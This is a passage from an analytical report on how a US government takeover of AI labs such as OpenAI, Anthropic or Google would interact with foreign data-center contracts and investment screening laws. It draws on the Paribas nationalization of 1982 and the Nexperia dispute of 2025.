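Stargate UAE is the only site in the table where OpenAI is known to have a direct role and the first phase is close to opening. The preliminary agreements might help a government-owned OpenAI start talks, but they would not give it any machines. In Norway, OpenAI's letter of intent lasted less than a year before another company signed for the space, so such agreements should not be counted as capacity.

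### Why Google is different

Google owns large data centers in several countries, including Finland, Belgium and the Netherlands, and designs many of its own AI chips. Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, both belong to Alphabet. If the US government bought all of Alphabet's shares, it would control the subsidiaries that own the buildings and machines, as well as the lab that trains the models. It wouldn't need to ask a landlord like G42 or a cloud company like Microsoft to let it use the data centers.

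The host states would keep their powers. Finland could still regulate the site and might be able to review the new owner. But Finland would have to act against the owner of the machines, whereas at Narvik, Microsoft would only have to refuse to rent the capacity to OpenAI.

Nationalizing Alphabet would also be a far bigger takeover. The company is worth trillions of dollars, and most of that value comes from businesses such as search and advertising that an AGI project doesn't need. The US government would own the search engine, email and phone software that billions of foreigners use. Host governments that might tolerate a data center owned by the US government could object strongly to that.

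Taking only Google DeepMind would be cheaper, but it would give up most of the advantage. The lab would come without Google's data centers, so it would have to rent compute, much as OpenAI does. DeepMind also began in London, and its original business is still an English company whose shares an American law could not simply transfer. As in the Rumasa case, Washington would do better to take the parent company in the US and control the English company through it.

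Even Google doesn't own all the computing capacity it uses. If it did take the London-area capacity that OpenAI gave up, a US government that owned Alphabet would rent that capacity from Nscale, but it would own Google's machines in Finland outright.

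## Change-of-control clauses and foreign investment screening

If the US government took over OpenAI by buying its shares, a supplier's contract or the host state's law could stop it from keeping the data center capacity the company rents abroad. The contract may include a change-of-control clause, which gives the supplier rights when its customer gets a new controlling owner. The host state may also have an investment screening law, which lets it review or block foreign acquisitions on security grounds.

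### What the clauses do

A change-of-control clause defines control, usually as holding more than half of the votes, though some contracts set a lower threshold or define it as the power to appoint most of the board. If someone gains control, a landlord can typically refuse consent or terminate the lease, and a lender can demand early repayment.

Suppose the cloud company at Northport, the invented site from earlier, could end the contract if its tenant were taken over. If chips were scarce, the company could rent them to someone else at a higher price, or charge the US government extra to stay. If chips were plentiful, it would probably keep the tenant.

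An assignment ban is narrower than a change-of-control clause because it only stops a party from transferring the contract to someone else. If the US government bought the lab's shares, the ban wouldn't apply, because the lab would still be the tenant. Moving the lease to a new federal agency would require the supplier's permission.

A government-action clause covers orders that make it illegal or impossible to perform the contract, regardless of who owns the two companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued an order of this kind in June 2026, barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. No shares changed hands, so a change-of-control clause would not have helped a foreign customer who lost the service.

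### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

OpenAI's contracts for Abu Dhabi are private. The best public guide to OpenAI's terms is its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave, which the companies signed in May 2025 and CoreWeave later filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That agreement is between two American companies under New York law, so an Emirati or British contract could differ a great deal.

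The agreement defines control as direct or indirect ownership of more than 50 percent of the voting interests. Neither side may assign the contract without the other's consent, "whether by operation of law or otherwise". However, either side may assign the whole contract without consent to an affiliate, or as part of a merger, an acquisition or a sale of substantially all its assets.

Nothing in the public text lets CoreWeave object to a new owner of OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have a say over a new owner of CoreWeave, since it must not unreasonably withhold its consent to "any change of Control". But CoreWeave blacked out the sentence before the consent provision, which could restrict who may take over OpenAI.

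CoreWeave has to serve OpenAI's affiliates if OpenAI asks, and their contract defines an affiliate to include any entity that controls the customer. The contract doesn't define "entity", but if the term covers governments, a US government with 51 percent of OpenAI's votes could use the machines itself. It could also have OpenAI assign the whole contract to a federal agency without asking CoreWeave. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta includes Meta's affiliates in the definition of the customer from the start.

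CoreWeave could still object that OpenAI may use the service only for its own and its affiliates' "business operations", a phrase that doesn't clearly cover a weapons program. A federal agency would also have trouble taking over the contract as written, because the customer promises to cover CoreWeave's losses from unlawful use, with no cap, and the Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from making open-ended promises of that kind. It would be easier for the government to leave OpenAI as the customer and give it instructions.

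Washington would be in a weaker position if it seized OpenAI's assets. The contract would then transfer by operation of law, so Washington would need CoreWeave's consent unless a court treated the seizure as an acquisition. The exceptions to the consent requirement also cover only transfers of the contract "in its entirety", so Washington could not use them to take only the orders it wanted.

CoreWeave has few grounds for terminating its contract with OpenAI. It can do so if OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to fix a serious breach. Unlawful use alone is not enough, because CoreWeave's only remedy for it is compensation. After a termination, CoreWeave must keep the machines running for a transition period, and then it may sell them or rent them to someone else.

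The insolvency term matters for Schneier and Sanders's plan for the government to take over OpenAI after investors abandon it, because a supplier could in principle cancel its contract just as the takeover began. American bankruptcy law often overrides such terms, but a court in Oslo or Abu Dhabi might enforce them.

CoreWeave may also suspend service for as long as it takes to obey a court or a regulator with authority over it. CoreWeave must warn OpenAI at once and help it challenge a law enforcement order or an injunction. OpenAI usually stops paying during the suspension. If government action or another event outside the parties' control blocks service for 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the affected order and get back any unused prepayment.

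If OpenAI's Gulf contract has similar terms, an Emirati order to shut down the cluster could excuse G42 from supplying it. That would depend on whether the order was beyond G42's control, which is open to question because the UAE's national security adviser controls the company.

After Poland's sugar crop failed, the Polish government banned exports, and Rolimpex, the state sugar exporter, dropped its contracts with an English merchant. Rolimpex blamed the ban, and in 1978 the House of Lords excused it because it was separate enough from the government, even though the government owned it. If the US government took over OpenAI and ordered it to stop serving foreign customers, OpenAI could try the same argument against them.

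CoreWeave redacted several other terms that would matter in a takeover, including the deadlines for fixing a breach, most of the liability caps and the length of the transition period. The prices are in separate order forms. Under the public terms, if a customer wants stricter security than the agreed standard, CoreWeave must provide it where practicable, at cost plus a margin. A government would probably want much stricter security, so its rent would go up.

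Some suppliers don't need a change-of-control clause to end a contract. InterCapital, an investment firm, says Anthropic's contract for SpaceX's Colossus clusters is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. If that is correct, SpaceX could drop a nationalized Anthropic without giving a reason.

### The loans behind the machines

Lenders also care who the customer is. According to a loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, CoreWeave had assigned part of a March 2025 agreement with OpenAI to a co-borrower. This is a common way to finance a data center, and it makes the lenders' repayment depend largely on OpenAI paying its rent.

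The change-of-control terms in such loans usually apply when the borrower changes owners, not when its customer does. If the borrower is taken over, corporate bondholders can often sell their bonds back to it for 101 percent of face value, and many bank loans become due immediately. Buying OpenAI would therefore not trigger most of these terms, but buying one of its suppliers could.

The terms of Nscale's $1.4 billion chip loan are not public, but if they include the usual change-of-control clause, a government that bought Nscale might need to repay the loan immediately or persuade the lenders to keep it in place. It might need to do the same for Nscale's other debts.

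### What 51 percent of Anthropic would buy

Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anyone can now buy its ordinary shares, but unlike at a typical company, owning 51 percent of them would not bring control.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the offering, describes two special classes of stock. A single Class F share belongs to a company the founders set up and carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the Class T stock, which lets it elect a majority of the board. Neither class has any claim on profits.

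If the US government bought 51 percent of the ordinary voting shares, it would have only about 25.4 percent of the total votes, because those shares carry 49.9 percent of them. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking, the purchase could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The founders could still outvote the government, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

The government could instead try to take the special shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company's filing also lists the Pentagon as a risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the filing may have left out the risk of a cheap seizure. Since the Class F and Class T shares have no economic rights, a court might set the compensation far below the value of the whole company. Porcaro doubts the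 price would be zero, because control is worth something, and he expects lawsuits and thinks engineers would leave. A court might also be skeptical of such a novel approach.

Whether a change-of-control clause applies might depend on which stock the government takes. Under a definition like CoreWeave's, taking the Class F share would count as a change of control because it has just over half the votes. Taking only the Class T stock might not, even though its holder could appoint most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the Class T stock alone might not give secure control.

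OpenAI raises the same difficulty. A commentary in Fortune (2026) says the company's nonprofit foundation has almost complete control over who sits on the board through a special share of Class N stock. The foundation owns only about 26 percent of the company, according to Porcaro. Whoever took over the foundation's rights could run OpenAI, but its suppliers' lawyers could argue for months about whether this was a change of control.

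Either route would also leave the company's debts and commitments in place. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a government that paid very little for two special shares would control a company that still had to pay for that compute.

### How British screening works

The UK's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 covers British and foreign buyers and deals of any value, according to Mondaq. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, defense and data infrastructure, buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before completing a deal. This applies when their shares or votes would rise above 25 percent, rise above 50 percent or reach 75 percent, or when they would gain enough votes to pass or block shareholder resolutions.

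Ministers can also "call in" smaller deals, meaning open a full security assessment, if the buyer gains material influence over a company's policy. The act also covers purchases of assets, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes. Assets can include land, equipment and source code, so a copy of a model's weights on a British server could probably qualify. Buyers don't have to report asset deals in advance, but ministers can still call them in.

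The British government treats a buyer that gets a majority stake in an American parent company as holding whatever the parent holds in Britain. A purchase of shares in a Delaware company can therefore require British approval even if no British shares change hands.

Once the government accepts a notice, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A full assessment takes up to 30 more working days, which ministers can extend by 45. The whole process can take 105 working days, or about five months, and longer if the buyer agrees.

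Buyers who skip a required approval face fines and possible prison sentences, and the acquisition has no legal effect in the UK. KPMG notes that the act also covers reorganizations within a corporate group, so Washington might need approval even to move a lab's British subsidiary to a separate holding company before the takeover.

The UK government plans to add every data center run by a third party to the list of sectors. Ministers confirmed this in March 2026 in their consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. Some respondents had asked for a minimum size, but ministers refused because a small data center can be critical and one buyer might acquire many of them.

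The AI category will narrow mainly to companies that create or modify AI systems, which would still include a frontier lab's British research office. The data center rule applies to whoever operates the building, so it would cover a purchase of Nscale but not a purchase of a lab that rents from Nscale.

The UK government says the current rules stay in force until Parliament receives and approves new regulations. In late September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, still described the changes as awaiting that step.

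### Five percent, then 51 percent

Suppose a lab based in Delaware has one class of shares. Its British subsidiary develops models and rents a cluster outside London from a cloud company, on terms like CoreWeave's. The US government first accepts a gift of 5 percent of the lab and later raises its stake to 51 percent.

| Who might have a say | At 5 percent | At 51 percent | What a refusal could achieve |
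|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | None | None in CoreWeave's public terms; consent or termination under a stricter contract | The lab loses the cluster |
| The cloud company's lenders | None | Usually none, because their borrower has the same owner | Very little while the rent keeps coming |
| British government | Can review the stake if it brings material influence | Must approve in advance, because the subsidiary develops AI | The sale or isolation of the subsidiary; the US government keeps the parent |

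The US government would not have to notify anyone in Britain of a 5 percent stake. If the stake were as passive as the one in Intel, ministers would have little reason to call it in for review. British competition officials, who also use a material influence test, rarely look at holdings below 15 percent. But if a golden share let the president decide where the lab could train its models, ministers could argue that it gave the US government influence over the British business.

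At 51 percent, the US government would count as holding all of the subsidiary's shares. It would cross all three thresholds at once and would have to notify the Cabinet Office, which runs the screening system. During the review, ministers could issue an interim order, such as one stopping the lab from moving British staff, code or equipment under American control.

If Britain then refused, the US government would still own 51 percent of the lab under American law, and British ministers could not restore the old board in San Francisco. They could order the lab to sell its British subsidiary or run it separately, and could probably limit the cloud company's services to the lab. Washington would lose a research office and a leased cluster, while the lab's main models and most of its computers stayed where they were.

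Washington might also go ahead without waiting, especially in a crisis. An English court could then have to decide whether directors chosen by the US government could give the subsidiary valid instructions. In the Rumasa dispute, English judges let Spain control an English company through its parent, but here an act of Parliament would make the acquisition void.

Ministers can validate such a deal afterward, and the dispute would probably end that way. A British government seems very unlikely to try to fine the US Treasury or jail its officials. It could instead protest, negotiate for a few weeks and then approve a takeover that had already happened.

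The result also depends on the lab's share structure. If the lab were Anthropic, buying 51 percent of the ordinary voting shares would give Washington only about a quarter of the votes, so Washington would not count as holding Anthropic's British subsidiary. Washington might still have to notify the British government if Anthropic itself, rather than only its subsidiary, developed AI in Britain. The Class F share would give Washington a majority of the votes, and it would then count as holding the subsidiary.

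### Rules in other host states

Australia screens foreign governments more strictly than private buyers. A trade agreement gives American companies high monetary thresholds for screening, but these don't apply to the US government. A foreign government investor generally needs approval to buy a direct interest in an Australian business, whatever the price. A direct interest is normally a stake of at least 10 percent, or less if it brings influence over the business.

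If the US government took a 20 percent stake in an American lab, the lab would become a foreign government investor under these rules. It would then need approval to start a new business in Australia or to take a long lease on land there, however small. Bernie Sanders's plan for a half stake would give OpenAI that status during its talks about the proposed NEXTDC site. The 5 percent stake on offer would usually keep it outside the rules.

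Norway's Security Act is more selective, with ownership rules that apply mainly to companies the authorities have designated as important to national security. In 2023, parliament voted to lower the first reporting threshold from one-third of the shares to 10 percent.

The Norwegian cabinet also has a reserve power to stop activity that threatens national security, whether or not a company is on the list. In 2021 it blocked Rolls-Royce, the British engineering company, from selling Bergen Engines, which supplied the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled buyer. Norway could use the same power over a data center, but would need a much stronger reason to do so against an ally.

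In the European Union, each member state makes the final decision on foreign investments, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. The current EU regulation lets member states consider whether a foreign government controls the buyer. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in certain fields, including AI. Member states have 18 months to adapt after it enters into force, so the requirement will not apply before 2027. To take over Alphabet, the US government might need separate approvals from Finland, Belgium and the Netherlands, where Google has data centers.

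The UAE has no general screening law like Britain's, but it restricts foreign ownership in strategic activities such as defense, banking and telecommunications, and some large deals need approval under competition rules. These rules weren't written with a takeover of OpenAI in mind. But the UAE could switch off the Abu Dhabi site, so it could demand different terms from OpenAI's new owner without a screening law. A company can appeal a British order in court, but it would have a much harder time contesting a decision by the Emirati national security adviser.

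### Would an ally refuse Washington?

The British government reviewed 1,220 notifications under its investment screening powers in the year to March 2026 and cleared 95.6 percent without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in the other 4.4 percent, about 54 deals, for closer review. RUSI counts nine final orders that year, only one of which blocked a deal. The buyer in that case had Chinese backing.

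Buyers linked to the United States accounted for 23 percent of call-ins, compared with 30 percent for China and 52 percent for the UK itself. One deal can count for several countries. American companies buy a lot of British businesses, so the US share is not evidence of suspicion, but it does fit RUSI's description of a system based on "cases, not countries". The government has also rejected a parliamentary committee's call for a fast track for approved "allied" capital, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

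France has blocked American buyers. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment for the French military. In 2023 it stopped Flowserve from buying the French subsidiaries of Velan, a Canadian valve maker, which supplied France's nuclear industry. Flowserve had wanted to buy all of Velan, and the whole deal collapsed.

The Velan case is the closest match to a lab with a foreign subsidiary, and it shows that a host state can block a much larger deal by refusing the transfer of a local subsidiary. But Flowserve was a private company that could abandon the deal. If the US government had decided that it had to control OpenAI for national security, it would be unlikely to give up over an office in London, and would instead sell the office or ignore Britain's refusal.

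An ally would also have to consider what it might lose by vetoing the deal. Britain relies on the United States for intelligence and for the missiles on its nuclear submarines, and British users would want to keep OpenAI's models. A veto would put all of this at risk without stopping the takeover. But RUSI reports that political concern about dependence on American technology has grown in Britain since Trump's reelection. A government that approved the deal would have to explain to voters why Washington now owned a company that British ministries relied on.

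### Conditions instead of a veto

British ministers could approve the takeover with conditions and so get something in return. They have often done this. In 2025, when the American instrument maker Quantum Design International bought Oxford NanoScience, the government required the buyer to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying from there. RUSI finds similar concerns about British supply in the cases of Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services, and David Brown Santasalo, a gear maker that the American investment firm Stellex was buying.

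Britain has treated a state-owned buyer in much the same way. In 2023 it let EDF, the French state-owned power company, buy turbine businesses from General Electric, with conditions to protect supplies to the Royal Navy. EDF is a closer parallel to a US AI lab under government control than an ordinary American company is, although the French government was not using EDF for a secret military project.

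For an AI lab, ministers could ask for a reserved share of the British cluster, a promise to keep the research office open and a rule that only cleared British staff could handle government data. These conditions would be fairly easy to enforce, because the machines and the staff are in Britain. Washington could probably accept them too, since it would have little use for the British cluster if it wanted to do one giant training run in the United States.

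Access to the models would be harder to guarantee. The subsidiary could promise to keep serving British hospitals and ministries, but it would need updated models from its American parent. If the US government barred foreigners from using the newest model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, the subsidiary would have to break either the British condition or the American order. Britain could fine the subsidiary, but that would not restore access to the model.

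Britain could protect itself better by insisting on a working copy of each new model on British machines, with a right to keep using it if the supply stopped. The copy would lose value as newer models came out, but hospitals and ministries would have time to find a replacement. Washington would find this condition the hardest to accept, because whoever held the copy could run the model without American permission.

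## The foreign subsidiaries of Paribas in the French nationalization of 1982

Officials who screen investments can only respond to a takeover, but the target's managers and partners can act before it happens. In October 1981, four months before the French state took over the bank Paribas, Paribas lost control of its Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries, and its chairman seems to have planned the loss.

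### Why Paribas was a hard case

François Mitterrand, a Socialist, won the French presidency in May 1981 after promising to nationalize major industries and private banks. In July his prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, told parliament that the government would do exactly what it had promised, according to Time's *The Premier outlines a sweeping blueprint for Socialist reform*. The nationalization bill covered five industrial companies, 36 banks and two financial groups, Suez and Paribas.

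Brooks (1981) reported in *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal* that Paribas had interests in 44 countries. Jacques de Fouchier, its honorary president, told a committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, that half the group's profits came from abroad. Fewer than a tenth of the group's 26,000 employees earned those profits.

Many of these profits depended on partnerships with private firms such as S.G. Warburg in London and A.G. Becker in the United States. According to de Fouchier, nearly all the partnership agreements had a form of change-of-control clause, which let one partner demand to buy back its shares if the other got new shareholders. *An unacceptable face* (White, 1981) mentions a contract with a big American oil company that could be cancelled if the state took over the bank.

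Pierre Moussa, the chairman, had friends among the new ministers and expected a compromise. He proposed to move the foreign business into a separate company, Paribas International, in which the state would hold only 20 percent. Some moderates in the government agreed. But the bill of September 17 included the whole group, with a promise to sell the foreign holdings later. Moussa told his staff, "I've been fooled and manipulated."

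### How the Swiss and Belgian companies got away

Moussa had apparently been preparing for a refusal. Brooks reports that Paribas moved almost $200 million of foreign assets from the French parent to its Swiss subsidiary, Paribas Suisse. Moussa also moved the parent's shares in Paribas Suisse to other companies in the group. When the left looked likely to win elections in the late 1970s, the board had already set up ventures in four European countries to get capital out of French reach, according to the company history *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*.

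In October a Geneva company called Pargesa offered $420 million for 60 percent of Paribas Suisse. Its backers included Becker and Power Corporation of Canada, and Paribas indirectly owned about 20 percent of each. Jacques Delors, the finance minister, forced Moussa to announce that Paribas opposed the bid. Pargesa got its 60 percent anyway, because the French parent no longer held the shares itself. By the time the lower house approved the nationalization bill, 332 to 154, the bank's friends had found what Time's *The bankers' flight back* called an "embarrassingly gaping hole" in it.

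The table gives the stakes that Paribas held, from the figures de Fouchier gave the committee and a 1984 report by the Sénat.

| Company | End of 1980 | November 1981 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paribas Suisse, a bank | 72.1% | 40% | 70% |
| Cobepa, a Belgian holding company | 59.6% | 35% | 37% |

Paribas's stake in the Swiss bank fell by 32 percentage points, but Pargesa acquired 60 percent of the bank. If both figures are right, the other 28 percent came from outside shareholders, who had held exactly 28 percent at the end of 1980. They had good reason to sell, because the bill offered no compensation to minority shareholders in subsidiaries.

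Paribas seems to have lost Cobepa because it lost its Swiss bank, Paribas Suisse. In November Paribas still held 35 percent of Cobepa, and Paribas Suisse held another 25.9 percent. Their combined stake was slightly larger than the group's had been a year earlier, but Paribas no longer controlled the Swiss bank's votes. Paribas kept 80 percent of its Belgian bank, which was a separate company.

Suez had the same warning and also owned a bank with a large foreign business, Indosuez. Philippe Malet, who spoke for Suez at the same hearings, had wanted to put the assets the state didn't need into a new company and give its shares to Suez's shareholders, but the government refused him too. The 1984 report describes no similar escape, and Indosuez apparently kept growing without trouble. Besides advance notice, the Paribas operation required a chairman willing to try it and partners ready to buy.

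### The case against Moussa

Moussa resigned on October 21 after his board disowned him. Three of the directors ran companies that were also on the nationalization list. On November 9 prosecutors charged him with currency offenses and with defrauding a client, which carried up to five years in prison.

These charges were unrelated to Pargesa. Brooks reports that the government could find nothing illegal in the separation of Paribas Suisse, so it returned to a 1980 customs investigation into 450 illegal Swiss accounts and $6.75 million in gold coins that the bank had allegedly smuggled to Canada for a French industrialist. White says that such cases normally ended in a fine and calls the prosecution "an act of vengeance".

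The only account of the outcome is *Demise*, a former insider's history of Becker on agbecker.us, which says that Moussa and his colleagues were "entirely acquitted". *Demise* gives no court or date, and it connects the charges partly to the sale of the subsidiaries, which contradicts the reports from 1981. The acquittal is therefore less certain than the charges.

In December a group of Communist senators demanded an inquiry that could propose ways to undo the sale (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981, *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*). They accused the opposition of using parliamentary procedure to give financiers time for such schemes. The nationalization bill had attracted more than 1,000 amendments. But a vote in Paris could not by itself take shares from a company in Geneva. The Swiss banking regulator had a say in the deal, and in November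 it had still not approved it.

### What the Constitutional Council decided

Parliament passed the bill on December 18, and opposition members took it to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down laws before they take effect. The members argued that international law prohibits a nationalization from having effects abroad.

The Conseil constitutionnel rejected this argument in its *Décision n° 81−132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982). It reasoned that the law governed the management of companies based in France, and that their managers' powers covered everything the companies owned, wherever it was. Any limits those managers met abroad would be a matter of fact and would not restrict parliament's right to legislate. The state could therefore claim Paribas's foreign shares through Paribas, although the Council did not promise that a Swiss court would help. Spain later claimed the sherry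 trademarks in much the same way, through its ownership of Rumasa.

The Council did strike down three articles that let the nationalized companies sell foreign subsidiaries where local laws or practices made this necessary, because nobody would supervise the boards' decisions. The government drafted a version that required a decree for each sale, but a committee of the Assemblée nationale (1982), the lower house, preferred to drop the articles. The Council also let the government leave foreign-owned banks out of the program, accepting that nationalizing them might cause trouble with other countries.

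Compensation was a bigger problem. For listed companies, the bill gave half the weight to the average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter to net assets and a quarter to ten times average annual profit. For a Paribas share, in francs, this came to:

0.5 × 211.09 + 0.25 × 321.66 + 0.25 × 163.58 = 226.86

Paribas put its own value at 608 francs a share in mid-1981, and the American investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated 674 to 754. The formula gave a lower value partly because it used the parent company's accounts, which left out most of what the subsidiaries owned and earned. By de Fouchier's figures, it would have given 348 francs if it had used the estimated value of the whole group's assets and its consolidated profits, and 427 if it had also adjusted for inflation.

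The Council found the formula unconstitutional for both reasons, and because it deprived shareholders of their 1981 dividends. The Council accepted payment in government-backed bonds, which shareholders could sell at once and the state would redeem over 15 years. Parliament had to pass a corrected law, and the state took over Paribas in February 1982.

De Fouchier had argued that unfair compensation would also put Paribas's foreign assets at risk. Shareholders could sue abroad and ask judges to freeze those assets, and he thought only a fair price would dissuade the judges. An underpriced takeover of Anthropic through its special shares would carry the same risk, at least for anything Anthropic owned abroad, but courts would have less to freeze where it only rented.

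### How Paribas regained control

According to the Sénat, Paribas held 47.5 percent of the Swiss bank in February 1982, and after the takeover it agreed with Pargesa to run the bank as equals. In May 1984 Pargesa sold Paribas another 22.5 percent, which gave the state-owned group 70 percent, although it still shared the management. Paribas never regained a majority of Cobepa, but it remained the largest shareholder and one of its executives chaired the board.

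The foreign partners were also less hostile than they had sounded. In 1981 Becker's chief executive said his firm would want to end the relationship as quickly as possible if the French government became a shareholder. Warburg and the Hong Kong finance company Sun Hung Kai also threatened to leave, according to Multinational Monitor (1981). Warburg did end its cross-shareholdings with Paribas in 1983, but Becker became wholly owned by Paribas by May 1984. The buy-back clauses let the partners leave, but several found it more profitable to stay.

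The American company Honeywell had a stronger contract with its partner in the French computer industry. If the government nationalized their joint company, Honeywell would get about $250 million, more than the joint company's entire capitalization. Multinational Monitor reported that this made the government hesitate. A foreign supplier that feared a US takeover of a lab could ask for a similar payment in its next contract. If Washington then took over the lab, it would have to pay the supplier, renegotiate or let the lab default.

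### Dilution before a takeover

A state that buys a parent company gets only what the parent controls on the day of the purchase. If the parent's stake in a subsidiary has fallen from 72 to 40 percent, the state gets the 40 percent and has to bargain with whoever holds the rest. Managers can reduce the stake by selling shares, having the subsidiary issue new shares to outsiders, or moving shares into a joint venture with a foreign partner. These are all ordinary transactions, which may be why French prosecutors found nothing to charge.

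Paribas had nine months between Mitterrand's election and the final nationalization law. Bernie Sanders's plan for a half stake in the largest AI companies would also give them plenty of notice, since Congress would have to pass it. Congress could ban transfers from the day someone introduced the bill, but a foreign buyer who had already paid could probably keep the shares under local law. If the government instead bought a lab quickly with the board's agreement, there would be much less time to transfer assets.

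Google would be the closest match to Paribas, because it has foreign subsidiaries with valuable property. If Google sold a majority stake in its Finnish data center company to European investors before a takeover, the US government would own Alphabet but only a minority stake in the Finnish company.

OpenAI mostly rents, so its partners would not need to buy anything. G42 could re-let its Abu Dhabi chips without raising $420 million or persuading shareholders to sell. It would need another tenant and a way out of its contract with OpenAI. Getting out could be difficult, because a contract like CoreWeave's gives the supplier few grounds for termination. Capacity without a firm contract is easier to lose, as OpenAI's experience at Narvik shows.

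OpenAI's managers could use Moussa's method on a lease. If the Abu Dhabi contract allows transfers to affiliates, as CoreWeave's does, OpenAI could assign it to a new Emirati subsidiary and then sell most of that subsidiary to Gulf investors. If the US government then nationalized OpenAI, it would get only a minority stake in the tenant. The government would lose some computing power, but the tenant would owe the rent.

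Unlike shares, model weights can be copied. When Pargesa acquired shares, the previous owners no longer had them, and Paribas could later buy some back. If an employee sent OpenAI's weights to a partner abroad before a takeover, the US government would still get the original and could train its next model from it, but it would no longer be the only one able to run the model. It could not reverse that loss by buying the copy, since the partner might have kept another. Pargesa also had to make an open bid, which alerted Delors, whereas copying the weights might leave no public trace.

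### Would American executives do it?

Moussa lost his job within weeks of the Pargesa bid and then faced a criminal trial, even though the share transfers were apparently legal. American executives would probably face greater legal risks, since anyone who sent weights abroad in defiance of an order like the Commerce Department's on Claude Fable 5 could be prosecuted.

They may also have less reason to try. Moussa believed that Paribas would lose clients in the United States, Asia and the Arab countries if the state owned it, and the state had offered his shareholders little more than a third of what the bank thought their shares were worth. OpenAI's shareholders would not have the same grievance if the government paid the market price. Some executives might welcome a takeover, since Sam Altman proposed giving the government a stake. Schneier and Sanders's plan to take over the labs cheaply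 after a crash would cause more resentment, although by then the labs might have little left abroad to move.

Foreign partners would face less pressure to cooperate. Sheikh Tahnoon would not be defying his own government if G42 found another tenant or MGX bought into an Emirati leaseholder. An American executive might still have to sign the sale to MGX, but G42 could start looking for a new tenant without telling anyone at OpenAI.

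## Nexperia: a state intervention in one country and a factory in another

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, still owns its Chinese subsidiaries but has had no control over them since October 2025. Unlike Paribas, which lost its Swiss bank through a sale of shares, Nexperia lost control without any sale. The managers of its largest packaging plant, in Dongguan in southern China, stopped obeying headquarters soon after the Dutch government gave itself a veto over the company's decisions.

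### A Dutch company with Chinese owners and Chinese plants

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics and ships more than 110 billion products a year. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, silicon discs that each hold many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. The head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70 percent of shipments came from the Dongguan plant before the dispute. If that share counts products rather than revenue, the plant shipped about 1.5 billion products a week.

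Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. This put Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen between a Chinese owner and Chinese subsidiaries. After the Netherlands acted against Wingtech's influence, the managers in Dongguan had to choose between their direct parent company in Nijmegen and Wingtech, which owned it.

### The veto and the court

On September 30, 2025, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used the act since it came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips for up to a year, as he explained in the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

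Karremans explained the order in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned outside the group. The day before the order, the United States had extended its export controls to companies at least half-owned by a firm on its trade blacklist, which already included Wingtech. Karremans insisted that he had acted without instructions from any other country.

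Some of Nexperia's own directors separately applied to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes. On October 7 the chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has lost only its majority of the votes, according to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

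The order was a form of soft nationalization, though Karremans rejected reports that the Netherlands had taken control of Nexperia. The court's measures went further than the order because they left Wingtech unable to outvote the managers in Nijmegen.

### Seven weeks in the autumn of 2025

China responded on October 4, eight days before the Dutch order became public. Its commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished and half-finished products, according to headquarters' *Update on company developments* (2025). The Dutch ministry later described this as a licensing requirement with long and unpredictable waits.

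On the weekend of October 18, Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees on WeChat that they could refuse any outside instruction its Chinese legal representative had not authorized, including those sent by Outlook or Teams, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands* adds that the unit promised to keep paying their salaries and bonuses itself.

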